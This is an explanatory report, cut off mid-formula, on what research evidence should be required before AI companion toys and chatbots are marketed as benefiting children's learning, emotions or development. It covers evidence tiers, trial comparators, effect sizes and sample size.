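# What evidence should be required before claiming that an AI companion benefits children's development

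## What do makers of AI companions claim to do for children?

An AI companion is a chatbot, toy or robot designed to hold an ongoing, friend-like relationship with its user. Current ones run on large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, so they can reply to almost anything a child says, whereas older talking toys played back recorded phrases. Companies sell these products to families as both fun and good for children, for example as a toy that teaches words or an app that eases loneliness. A benefit claim is any statement, express or implied, that using a product improves a child's learning, emotional state or development. How much evidence such a claim needs depends on exactly what the maker says, and makers' wording varies widely.

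### Companions, assistants and tutors

A companion differs from other AI products in offering a relationship, whatever the hardware. Assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini carry out tasks, and tutors teach subjects such as fractions or a second language, but a companion has no task to finish. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sorted chatbots by their marketing and classed as companions those sold mainly as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance, or as a remedy for loneliness. A California bill against toys with "companion chatbots" uses a similar definition, which Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* paraphrases as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and meets social needs through human-seeming features and a sustained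 relationship. The bill is now law, and *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that it will pause sales of such toys to children under 16.

One AI companion toy is bondu, a 12-inch plush animal that costs $299.99 and speaks 27 languages. Its maker, also called bondu, markets it for children aged 4 to 8 and says that it remembers past conversations. Miko sells a robot, the Miko 3, for ages 5 to 10. It moves on wheels, recognizes faces and voices, and has a screen for a face. The company calls it a child's "New Favorite Playmate". Character.AI is a chatbot app where users talk with invented characters. More children in the Australian survey had used it than any other companion.

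Some children use AI assistants as companions, and some companions also offer tutoring. Half of the children who had used an assistant told Herbert and colleagues that they had used one for personal or social reasons, such as getting health advice or just chatting. Among companions, the Miko 3 has a spelling game and a "Learning buddy", and bondu's app lets parents schedule practice sessions. This overlap matters because the evidence for tutors is better than the evidence for companions. In *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, the Society for Research in Child Development accepts that children can learn from AI tutors, but recommends that AI for children stick to bounded tasks and avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation. A study showing that a spelling program teaches spelling provides very little evidence about the companion that includes it.

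### How many children use them

Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. Of these, 78% had used an AI assistant at some time and 8% had used an AI companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI had been used by 5%, and Anima AI and Chai by 2% each. Companion use was more common among teenagers (10%) than among 10-to-12-year-olds (6%), and 43% of the companion users' parents knew about it. Only 4% of the children surveyed had used a companion in the previous four weeks.

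The true figure could be higher. The researchers recruited children through their parents, from an online panel of people who volunteer for surveys, and they note that some children may not report companion use because they are embarrassed or don't want a parent to know. The survey covered apps and online platforms but not toys, and its youngest respondents were older than the children bondu targets.

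The only figures for toys are sales estimates, and they are poor. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, reports that 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them designed for education. That number appears to come from SNS Insider, a firm that sells market reports. A competing report, Global Info Research's *Global AI Interactive Toys Market 2026* (2026), puts production that year at 34.36 million units and the world market at $2.8 billion. But IT之家's *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026), a Chinese technology news item citing industry ministry figures, puts China alone at 29 billion yuan, or roughly $4 billion, and Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. These sources presumably count different things as AI toys, so an estimate can't be much more precise than tens of millions of units a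 year.

In a poll by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews children's media, nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered buying one (*AI in the Toy Box*, 2026).

### Three kinds of claim

Makers claim that AI companions have learning, emotional and developmental benefits for children, and they often combine two or three of these claims in a single line of marketing copy.

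A learning claim is about an identifiable piece of knowledge or skill. Haivivi's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Toys*, which promotes a talking device for plush toys, tells parents that through dialogue "children improve vocabulary, communication skills, and reasoning". The Little Learners Toys' *Watch Them Grow* offers answers that build vocabulary "during the critical language window", for ages 3 to 4. Miko's Best Buy listing says the Miko 3's games and puzzles help "sharpen focus and problem-solving skills". Some of these claims are vaguer than others, but vocabulary is easy to measure, since a short test can show whether a child knows what a word like "burrow" means.

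Emotional claims are about how the child feels. For its youngest users, bondu promises "comfort and confidence" from gentle routines and friendly dialogue. On loneliness, the company quotes the mother of a seven-year-old, who reports that the toy "helped our daughter feel less alone as an only child". Chatbot companions rely on emotional claims more than toys do, since they mainly sell friendship and emotional support. An emotional claim can be true even if the effect is brief, as when a toy cheers up a sad child for a single evening.

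A developmental claim promises lasting change in a child's social skills, language or self-control. reach.dog's *Interactive AI ChatterLocket* is unusually explicit, saying that children who chat with the seller's talking plush are developing "crucial skills that last a lifetime", including emotional intelligence. In October 2025 bondu was telling parents that conversations with its toy help children "grow social-emotional skills", and its current copy for ages 7 to 9 says the toy supports "growing independence". Curio, which makes a range of talking plush characters, ends *How AI Toys Support Learning & Development* by calling AI toys "an investment in how your child thinks, learns and grows".

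Much of this copy uses vague verbs. Read strictly, "supports early reading" describes only what a toy does, not whether the child reads any better. Few parents will read it that way, so it makes sense to treat such lines as implied benefit claims. The same word can also fit two categories. Miko asks whether parents would like their child to be "a more confident speaker". This is an emotional claim if it means being at ease while talking to the robot, but a developmental claim, which is much harder to support, if it means putting a hand up in class next year.

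Makers may emphasize learning partly because parents want it. In the Common Sense Media poll, 70% said that helping their child learn was extremely or very important in an AI toy. Only 22% wanted the toy to be a companion, and 56% said they did not. Yet Emily Goodacre, who studied one of Curio's toys with colleagues at Cambridge, told Spichak that companionship is prominent in the advertising. Two US senators have also written a letter expressing concern about the toys.

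Developmental claims require the most evidence because, unlike the other claims, they require a change that lasts and that appears when the product is not there. A researcher can test a learning claim by quizzing the child on Friday about the words the toy used that week, but testing a developmental claim means coming back months later to watch the child with other people, perhaps in a quarrel over a swing or reading aloud to a class. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who works on early language, gave Spichak the example of social robots. Anxious readers find it easier to read to a robot, she said, but they still need to be able to read in front of humans.

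Curio's *How AI Toys Can Help Kids Learn* claims more than its sources support. It cites a 2015 MIT experiment on whether children become more curious through contact with a robot. By Curio's account, about 48 children took part, and each spent 15 minutes with the robot. An experiment that short can show how a robot affects a child's behavior during the session, but not whether it affects the child's development. The article also attributes the findings of a review of 33 studies to AI toys, although the review, judging by its title in Curio's source list, is about chatbots for language education. Curio acknowledges in the article that none of the 33 studies used its products.

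### Why a child's progress proves little

Suppose a maker gives its toy to 200 five-year-olds, tests their vocabulary in September and again in March, and finds that the average score has gone up by a fifth. The maker could advertise this gain, but the scores would have risen without the toy, because five-year-olds pick up words all the time from parents, teachers and each other. Taking the same test twice also raises scores. The gain combines these effects with any effect of the toy, and no one can separate them using only the two scores.

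One of Curio's other citations makes the case nicely. Two researchers in India, Agnes and Srinivasan, split 60 undergraduates who were learning English into two groups of 30. One group studied with flashcards plus memory aids that an AI had generated, the other with flashcards alone. Both groups improved significantly. The AI group finished on about 41.93 and the flashcard group on 38.47. Had the researchers tested only the AI group, its entire gain would have looked like the work of the AI. With the second group in view, and assuming that the two started level, the AI can claim at most the 3.46 points between them. (The participants were adults and no toy was involved, as Curio acknowledges. In Curio's *Do AI Toys Improve Memory and Attention in Children?* the company still answers its own question with "yes, but it is not a strong yes".)

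Timing can also make a toy seem more effective than it is. Parents are more likely to buy a confidence-building toy when their child is going through a shy or unhappy period. These periods tend to pass anyway, but parents credit the toy for the improvement.

Testimonials have all these problems and some of their own. In bondu's *Where questions turn into adventures*, a mother says her three-year-old used the toy to practice words with "v" in them, which turned into a Viking adventure. The practice was homework from the boy's speech therapist, so if his speech has improved, the therapy is at least as likely a cause as the toy. Makers also choose which parents to quote, and they are unlikely to choose a family that returned the toy. IT之家 reports that returns have become a conspicuous problem for the industry in China.

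Parents also don't see everything. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, while the organization's testers rated 27% of the outputs in their assessment as inappropriate for children. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the testers deliberately asked the toys sensitive questions. Still, a third of the parents said they were unsure, which suggests that parents' reports are limited evidence of what the toys say.

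The natural remedy is to compare children who have the product with children who don't, but their families also differ. A household that spends $300 on a toy because it promises learning probably has more money than average, and may well have more books and parents who read aloud every night. Its children would score higher on a vocabulary test with or without the toy. The bias can also run the other way. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, against 7% of children without any disability. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore show worse mental health among users, even if the companions were helping them.

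### Randomized, quasi-experimental and correlational studies

In a correlational study, researchers record whether people use a product and how they are doing, but don't assign anyone to use it. The comparison of users and non-users just described is an example. Researchers can adjust statistically for factors such as income or age, but only if they measured them.

In a quasi-experimental study, researchers compare children who have the product with children who don't, but something other than chance decides who gets it. One nursery might receive the toys in autumn while a similar nursery nearby waits until spring. The comparison can be quite informative if the researchers test both groups at the start and match them well. However, a difference that nobody recorded, such as a better teacher in the first nursery, could always explain the result.

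A randomized trial assigns children to groups by chance, so families who read every night, shy children, and any traits nobody measured are spread across both groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to what they received. Randomization does not protect against children dropping out of one group faster than the other, and in a very small trial chance alone can leave the groups unbalanced.

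### Effect size and confidence interval

Say that a trial has run and the children with the companion average 52 on a language test, while the comparison group averages 50. Whether two points is a lot depends on how much children's scores vary to begin with. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Dividing the difference by it gives the effect size. With a standard deviation of 10:

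(52 − 50) ÷ 10 = 0.2

If the standard deviation were 4, the same two points would make an effect size of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results from tests with different scales comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 means that the average child in the companion group outscores about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If one child were picked at random from each group, the child with the companion would score higher about 56% of the time.

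A trial tests only some children, and another sample would have given a somewhat different answer. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Researchers mostly use the 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the same trial many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true difference. For two equal groups of n children, the interval extends about 1.96 × 10 × √(2/n) points on either side of the observed difference of 2, so it narrows considerably as more children take part.

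| Children in each group | 95% interval, in points | 95% interval, as effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.2 to 8.2 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.8 to 4.8 | −0.08 to 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

With 20 children in each group, the result is compatible with a companion that does real good and with one that sets children back. With 100 in each group, the interval still includes zero. With 400, a benefit is fairly clear, though it could be very small.

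Makers seldom report enough detail for their numbers to be read this way. iClarified's *Miko 3* (2025), a deals page that repeats sales copy for the robot, reports that children who "actively use" it show a 55% increase in engagement with academic activities. It does not explain how engagement was measured or what happened to children without the robot, and the word "actively" suggests that less keen users were left out. Curio's flashcard example has a comparison group, but the company gives no standard deviation. The gap of 3.46 points would be an effect size of about 0.35 if the standard deviation was 10, but a very large effect size, above 1, if it was 3.

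## How is evidence for educational technology ranked, and where would a companion fall?

Schools receive much the same sales copy as parents. In the United States, they can judge it against the four tiers of evidence for educational programs defined in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA): strong, moderate, promising, and demonstrates a rationale. Toy companies don't have to use these tiers, but they are the nearest thing to an agreed American standard for claims that a product helps children learn. Companies that sell to schools also have a commercial reason to reach a higher tier. Soleanicov and Hills point out in *We still don’t have enough evidence in EdTech* that school districts and federal funders increasingly take the tiers into account.

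### The four ESSA tiers

For each of the top three tiers, the act requires at least one well-designed study in which the program had a statistically significant effect on student outcomes. (Roughly, a result is statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.) Strong evidence requires an experiment, moderate evidence a quasi-experiment, and promising evidence a correlational study. The act gives few other details, but the U.S. Department of Education added numerical requirements in a regulation it uses to award competitive grants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*.

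Under the regulation, strong evidence (Tier 1) comes from an experiment, usually a randomized trial, with at least 350 students at more than one site. A site can be a school, a district, a city or a state. The study's population and setting must also overlap with those of the intended use, so a trial with teenagers in rural schools would not be strong evidence for six-year-olds in a city. Several small trials can be combined to reach 350 students if each meets the other requirements.

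In a trial of exactly 350 students, with 175 in each group, the confidence interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the effect size. The observed effect would have to be larger than that to be significant, although researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for the children's earlier scores. But a trial of 10,000 students could qualify for the top tier with an effect size of 0.04, which is too small for any teacher to notice.

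Moderate evidence (Tier 2) has the same size and site requirements, but a quasi-experiment is enough. The study must match the population or setting of the intended use, but doesn't have to match both.

Promising evidence (Tier 3) has no minimum sample size. A correlational study qualifies if the researchers control statistically for selection bias, meaning the ways people who use a program already differ from people who don't. Trials too small for the higher tiers are also placed in Tier 3.

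A program demonstrates a rationale (Tier 4) if it has a logic model and good research suggests that at least one key part of the program is likely to work. A logic model is a diagram or written account of how a program's parts should produce its outcomes. The act also requires that someone be studying the program's effects, but the regulation's definition does not. Neither requires evidence that the program itself has helped a child.

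### How the What Works Clearinghouse rates a study

The top two tiers depend on study ratings from the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), a federal service that reviews education research. Under its current handbook, What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a study can meet the standards without reservations, meet them with reservations, or not meet them. Strong evidence needs the highest rating, and moderate evidence needs at least the middle one. Promising evidence needs no rating, and correlational studies couldn't meet the standards.

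Randomized trials start out eligible for the highest rating and quasi-experiments for the middle one. Reviewers then look for flaws, some of which disqualify a study. A study fails if all the children with the product have one teacher and all the others have a different teacher, because nobody can separate the product's effect from the teacher's. It also fails if its only outcome tests are unreliable or favor children who used the product, for instance by testing words that only they had practiced.

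A trial can lose its highest rating because of attrition, the loss of participants before the final test. Suppose that 60 children get a talking toy and 60 do not. Over the term, 20 children in the toy group get bored and drop out, while the other group loses 3. The 40 who remain in the toy group enjoyed the toy and may well be more talkative than average. Although the groups were alike at the start, the researchers could now be comparing keen talkers with a mixture of children. WWC reviewers therefore look at both the total loss, here 19%, and the difference in loss between the groups, here 33% against 5%.

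A trial with high attrition can still meet the standards with reservations, but its researchers may have to show baseline equivalence, meaning that the children left in each group had similar scores before the study began. Researchers who run quasi-experiments always have to address baseline equivalence because they don't assign children to groups at random. The American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019), a chart of the tiers, lowers a trial with high attrition to Tier 2, and to Tier 3 if it also lacks baseline equivalence.

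### Unfavorable and null results

A program can lose its tier because of a significant unfavorable result. The regulation excludes a study from the top three tiers if the study or a WWC report on the program contains an "overriding" significant negative effect on a relevant outcome. The American Institutes for Research chart calls such effects "countervailing" and counts those from any other well-designed experiment or quasi-experiment.

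Under the regulation, null results don't override a positive one. Suppose researchers run five trials of a companion, and one finds a significant gain in vocabulary while the other four find no clear difference. A WWC report on the companion would average all five. But under the regulation a single study is enough to earn a tier, so the maker could rely on the successful trial alone, even though anyone who read all five would doubt the gain.

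Something similar can happen within one trial. If a toy has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain.

The U.S. Department of Education's advice to schools is more demanding than the rule. In *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2016), the department points out that the law requires only "at least one study" but tells schools to "consider the entire body of relevant evidence". The 2023 revision again tells them to ask what most studies of a program find, including the null and negative ones. That edition omits the rule on negative effects from its criteria for promising evidence, though the current regulation includes it. For a companion with one good trial and several disappointing ones, the department's advice is a much better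 guide than the tier.

### The clearinghouse since the cuts of 2025

The WWC is part of the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the Education Department's research arm. In February 2025, the department began canceling IES contracts. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report from Congress's audit office, counts 108 terminated contracts. By the end of January 2026, 170 of IES's 192 staff had left. IES has hired at least nine people since September 2025, most of them former employees.

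The WWC kept reviewing studies after the cuts. Education Research Report's blog notice *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026) reported 271 new reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026. Later in February, the department released a plan for IES by an adviser, Amber Northern, who recommended narrowing the WWC to practice guides and other tools for educators. The department did not commit to adopting the plan, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). Brookings' *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes* notes that Congress has roughly maintained the institute's funding, but GAO found in December that IES still had no documented strategy.

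Northern's plan would make it harder for the maker of a companion to get a federal rating. As Education Next (2026) describes it, the WWC would stop judging which studies are rigorous and which programs are "evidence-based". It would instead produce guides to good practice, which cover teaching methods, such as ways to teach writing, rather than branded products. The regulation would still define the tiers, and the department could still assess individual studies against the 2022 handbook, but it does that for grant applicants, so a toy company would probably have to seek a public rating elsewhere.

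### Evidence for ESSA, Digital Promise and England's padlocks

One alternative is Evidence for ESSA, a Johns Hopkins University website that rates school programs. Its latest rules, *Standards and Procedures* (2026), keep the threshold of 350 students and require at least two schools, but are stricter than the WWC's in several ways. Most programs must run for at least ten weeks between a student's first exposure and the final test, whereas the WWC has no minimum. Studies must take place in US schools, while the WWC also accepts those from other English-speaking countries such as Britain and Australia. For the top two tiers, attrition can differ between groups by at most 15 percentage points, so the invented toy trial above, with a gap of 28, would not qualify. Small trials and all quasi-experiments must show that the groups' average pretest scores were within 0.25 standard deviations of each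 other. Even a Tier 3 rating requires 30 students and two teachers in each group, and the site does not rate Tier 4.

Evidence for ESSA also rejects studies that count only the children who used a program a certain amount. That rule would exclude Miko's engagement figure, which covers only children who "actively use" the robot.

Some of the site's rules are fairly lenient. Since June 2026, a significant gain in a single grade can earn a rating if the analysis for that grade meets the other requirements. A study can also reach Tier 3 if its result is significant only when analysts ignore how children are grouped into classes. Classmates share a teacher, so their scores tend to be similar, and ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. The site advises treating Tier 3 ratings as preliminary.

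Digital Promise, an American nonprofit, certifies individual products. Its *Evidence-Based Edtech* lists the requirements for a Tier 3 certificate, which include a logic model with at least five citations and an annotated bibliography covering five design decisions. The maker must also have one well-designed study of the product, make the research basis easy for the public to find, and sign a letter on student privacy. The study can be correlational. The certificate expires after two years. This is a sensible rule for companions because a maker can replace the language model inside a toy at any time, and the evidence may then no longer apply to the product.

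England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, judges whether a program worked separately from how far to trust the result, whereas the ESSA tiers combine the two. It rates the security of a trial's main result from zero to five padlocks. Reviewers consider the design, the smallest effect that the trial was large enough to detect, and the share of pupils lost from the trial. They can then remove padlocks for other problems, such as groups that differed at the start. A large, careful trial that finds no benefit can earn five padlocks, but it would earn no ESSA tier. A secure finding that a toy has no benefit would still be useful to parents.

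### Placing an invented companion

Take an invented companion called Pip, a talking plush fox for five- and six-year-olds. Its maker wants to advertise that Pip "builds vocabulary" and has four pieces of evidence. A decision tree from CADRE, a network for education researchers, starts with each study's design and then moves on to its quality, results and size. Pip's evidence would come out like this:

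| Pip's evidence | Place on the ladder | What the maker could say |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 stars from 3,000 parents | Below Tier 4 | Parents who reviewed Pip like it. |
| A logic model citing research on how children learn words | Tier 4, if a study is under way | Research on word learning informed Pip's design. We are testing whether it works. |
| A usage study of 400 children who own Pip | Tier 3 at best | Children who talk to Pip more know more words. We don't know whether Pip is the reason. |
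| A randomized trial with 120 pupils in one school | Tier 3 | In one school, pupils who had Pip for 12 weeks did better on a vocabulary test than pupils who didn't. |

The ratings have no comparison group. Soleanicov and Hills place educators' feedback, case studies and simple usage studies in a category of "preliminary evidence" outside the four tiers. Parents' reviews belong there too. Evidence for ESSA will publish independent satisfaction surveys next to a program's results but never counts them toward the program's rating.

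The logic model is that Pip asks open questions, introduces new words and repeats them over several days. The maker cites studies in which children learned words this way from adults. These studies give good reason to expect some benefit from Pip, but an adult can see what the child is looking at and notice when she has misunderstood. The studies don't show whether a plush fox does nearly as well.

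In the usage study, the children who talk to Pip most have the largest vocabularies, even after the researchers adjust for age and family income. That adjustment may be enough for Tier 3 under the regulation, but it does not address the most likely alternative explanation, that children who already know a lot of words enjoy talking to a toy more. Evidence for ESSA would reject the study because it compares heavy users with light users and has no group without Pip.

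The U.S. Department of Education's own example of this tier has a similar weakness. In *Tier 3*, a brief for schools, an imaginary district offers a science app to 100 students in four classrooms, who can use it or ignore it. Researchers measure how strongly the students identify with science before and after, and find that app use is associated with higher scores. The district calls this promising but wants Tier 1 or Tier 2 evidence before paying for the app in every school. Pip's maker should be at least as cautious about its usage study.

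Pip's trial is much better. The school randomly assigns 60 pupils to have Pip and 60 to carry on as usual, and nearly all of them take the final test, which the maker did not design. The Pip group scores 0.4 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.76. WWC reviewers could give this trial their highest rating, because the school is not a confounding factor when both groups attend it. But the upper tiers require more pupils and more than one site, so the trial falls in Tier 3.

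The trial therefore falls in the same tier as the usage study, although only the trial is good evidence that Pip caused the difference. A parent who saw an "ESSA Tier 3" badge on the box would have to find out which study it was based on. Combining the four items does not raise the tier. A second trial would raise it if it had at least 230 pupils in other schools, met the same standards and also found a significant gain. Together, the two trials could then count as Tier 1 for schools like the ones that took part.

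### How well the tiers fit companions

Pip's maker sells to families, but the tiers are for schools. Strong evidence has to match the intended use in both population and setting, so even a very large classroom trial would be only moderate evidence for a toy used in a child's bedroom. This restriction is reasonable because a teacher decides when the fox is used in class, while at home a child might talk to it for two hours. The regulation allows for home trials, because families in several cities would count as several sites, but Evidence for ESSA accepts only studies in schools.

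Outcomes are also easier to choose for schools, because they already use established tests of reading and mathematics. A companion's promise of "growing independence" could mean many things, so its maker could choose the measure that makes the product look best.

Companions also combine several activities, and the regulation lets evidence apply to just one of them. A robot's spelling game could have strong evidence while its friend-like conversation had none, so a tier is informative only if the maker names the part it applies to. When researchers test a whole package, they struggle to tell which parts made the difference, as the Education Endowment Foundation's *Changing how we think about ‘what works’* explains. Brookings' *A more expansive approach to studying what works in education* argues that research on what works neglects how and why a program works, and when it is unlikely to. If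 Pip's pupils learned words from its questions, a plain vocabulary app that asked the same questions might do just as well without posing as a friend.

The most serious gap is that a program can rank well despite social harm. Under the regulation, only a negative effect on a relevant outcome can override a positive one, and relevant outcomes are those the program's designers set out to improve. If Pip's stated goal was vocabulary, and its users learned more words but played less with other children, the loss of play would not affect its tier. Evidence for ESSA does cover social relationships and emotional well-being, but as separate domains, and a negative effect overrides a positive one only within the same domain. Pip could keep a good rating for language despite a bad result for relationships. More probably, there would be no result for relationships, because the rules don't require researchers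 to measure them. This gap matters more for a companion than for reading software because a companion offers children a friendship.

A fair defense of the tiers is that they let new products start with weaker evidence. Nobody can run a 350-student trial of a product that no school has tried, and even established companies often have little evidence. When the Jacobs Foundation, a Swiss funder of education research, commissioned a review of 53 companies in its portfolio that serve schools, 21% had a study eligible for a tier, and 45% of those studies were rigorous enough to qualify. By Soleanicov and Hills' figures, that is about five companies. If only strong evidence counted, nearly all the others would be excluded and have less reason to begin testing. The foundation also offered to match what companies spent on a qualifying study, and many accepted quickly.

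The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4*, a brief on the lowest tier, uses an imaginary district to show how the process should work. The district finds no rigorous evidence on a science app, so it writes a logic model and tries the app with 100 students in four classrooms for eight weeks. It keeps activity logs and surveys students and teachers before and after, then uses the results to plan a better study.

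That defense is persuasive for schools, where a district can watch the pilot and stop it. A family that buys Pip has no evaluator, and the maker gets paid whether or not a trial ever follows. The defense also supports letting people try a product, which is different from claiming that it works. Pip's maker could sell the fox as a toy during a trial and leave "builds vocabulary" off the box until the results are in.

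## What should a randomized trial compare the companion with, and for how long?

If Pip's maker runs a larger trial, it has to decide what the children without Pip will get instead. Researchers call this alternative the comparator, and a trial can only show how the companion performs against it. If half the children get Pip and the other half get nothing, better vocabulary scores in the Pip group would show that Pip is better than nothing, but giving children a library card might also improve their scores.

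### Two trials with university students

Two trials of chatbots and loneliness show how much depends on this choice. Both enrolled university students, so the results can't support a claim about what a companion does for a six-year-old, but the designs are still instructive.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks with users about their mood and suggests activities. In autumn 2024 the researchers enrolled 486 undergraduates at three American colleges and randomly assigned each to the app or a waitlist. They asked students with the app to use it at least two days a week, while students on the waitlist kept whatever support their college already offered. They measured loneliness with a three-question scale at the start and every two weeks for six weeks.

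Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell about 0.05 points more every two weeks among students with the app (p = 0.04, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the app did nothing). These students also reported a greater sense of belonging and more positive moods. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

The waitlist rules out the explanation that students got less lonely just by settling into the term, because the students on the waitlist were settling in too. But it can't show that the AI caused the difference. Students with the app also had a regular task, a sense that someone was looking after them, and activities such as giving a compliment or writing down three good things. A printed list of the same activities might have worked as well. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control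 group (one that gets something else to do), they can't rule out that general engagement had an effect. Two of them work for the app's maker, and a third holds shares in it.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. The third wrote one sentence a day about how things were going. According to the university's own account, UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, all three groups used the messaging app Discord and completed a standard loneliness scale before the study and on day 15.

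Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who texted Sam did no better than those who wrote a sentence in a journal.

Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and a maker that measured only mood could have advertised that result. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) also reports that students exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day with Sam, about as many as the human pairs did, and that Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' did.

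The comparison with a peer is harder to interpret than the comparison with a journal, because the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and a fellow student can also invite you to a study group. By the end, a third of the students in the peer group had exchanged contact details. The whole difference therefore shouldn't be credited to human messages being better than Sam's. Still, someone choosing between handing out chatbots and pairing up students would want to count those advantages, because they come with having a real partner. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

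Flourish may have done well only because its comparator was so weak, but the trials also differed in length, and Sunnie encourages users to do things with other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) adds some support for the weak-comparator explanation. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. So in both trials where the other group had a simple task, the chatbot did not reduce loneliness. Two trials are not many, and a firmer answer would require testing one product against several comparators at once.

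### Which comparator supports which claim

For Pip, the options look like this:

| The other children get | What a better result with Pip would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, or a place on a waitlist | Having Pip is better than carrying on as usual. | Whether any new toy, or any extra attention, would do the same |
| A picture book or an ordinary plush fox, with the same words to learn | Pip adds something to the material and to the fun of a new toy. | Whether a simple recording would add as much |
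| A tablet app that teaches the same words | Pip's format works better than a screen exercise. | Whether Pip is anywhere near as good as a person |
| Regular time with another child | Pip does more than a playmate for the outcome tested. | Whether the result holds for a close friend |
| A parent who reads or talks with the child | Pip does more than a parent does in the same time. | Whether parents would keep it up without a researcher asking |

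A waitlist is a good enough comparison if the maker claims only that "children with Pip learned more words than children without it." Calling Pip "the smarter way to build vocabulary" implies that it beats other ways, so that claim requires a comparison with a book or an app. A claim about loneliness needs a harder comparison, because for an only child like the one in bondu's testimonial, the realistic alternative to the toy is another child to play with. Li and colleagues' result is a reason to include that comparison, even though their students were much older.

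The comparison also has to be fair, because a company can make almost any toy look good by comparing it with a dull worksheet. If the Pip group gets a demonstration, a friendly researcher on the phone and weekly reminders, the book group needs the same. Cost matters too, since a bondu costs as much as a few dozen picture books, and most families would like to know which purchase would help their child more.

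None of these comparators isolates the effect of the friendship that makes Pip a companion. To measure that effect, the maker would have to build a second fox that asks the same questions about the same words but doesn't claim to miss the child or remember her birthday. If children learned equally well from both foxes, their learning would not be a reason to include the friendship.

### Separating the AI from the advice

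A trial in rural China uses this kind of design, although its chatbot is for parents and isn't a companion. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for: AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe randomly dividing 78 primary-school classes in a county in Hunan province into three sets of 26. The classes contain 2,505 fourth- and fifth-graders with at least one parent at home. Parents in one set received a guidebook adapted from UNICEF's parenting guidelines, parents in another got access to a chatbot the researchers had trained on the same material, and parents in the third got no guidance.

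Comparing the guidebook with no guidance tests the advice. Comparing the chatbot with no guidance tests the advice and the AI together, which is all that most makers would test. Comparing the chatbot with the guidebook tests whether it helps to deliver the advice in conversation, when a parent needs it. Chu and colleagues expect the chatbot to do better than the guidebook, but say that if the guidebook performs as well or better, it offers a low-cost option for wide use.

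Parents in the chatbot group also received a live demonstration and a user manual, so part of any advantage might come from the coaching. The plan is inconsistent about whether those parents get the guidebook. The main text describes the chatbot and the guidebook as alternatives, but an appendix gives the chatbot group both. The comparison shows what a chatbot adds to a book if those parents have both, or whether it can replace a book if they have only the chatbot.

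Shi and Yue (2026) registered another Chinese trial, *Using AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance to Promote Early Childhood Development*, that doesn't separate the effect of an AI app from the effect of the curriculum offered with it. Caregivers at some parenting centers get the app and a child development curriculum, while those at other centers get the standard services. If the children in the app group do better, the curriculum may be the reason. The trial can still show whether the whole package is worth offering.

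Chu and colleagues' main outcomes are the children's Chinese and mathematics scores and their answers to a ten-item depression questionnaire. The guidance ran from September 2025 to the end of January 2026. The researchers registered their plan two weeks later, before they expected to have the final data, and they plan to finish their report in January 2027.

### How many children a trial needs

A trial with too few children will usually miss a real benefit. The number required depends mainly on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. With n children in each group, the standard error of the effect size (roughly, how far chance typically moves the result) is about √(2/n). UC Davis' *Practical considerations for sample size calculations in clinical research* (2015) gives the smallest reliably detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which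 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Setting the effect size d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

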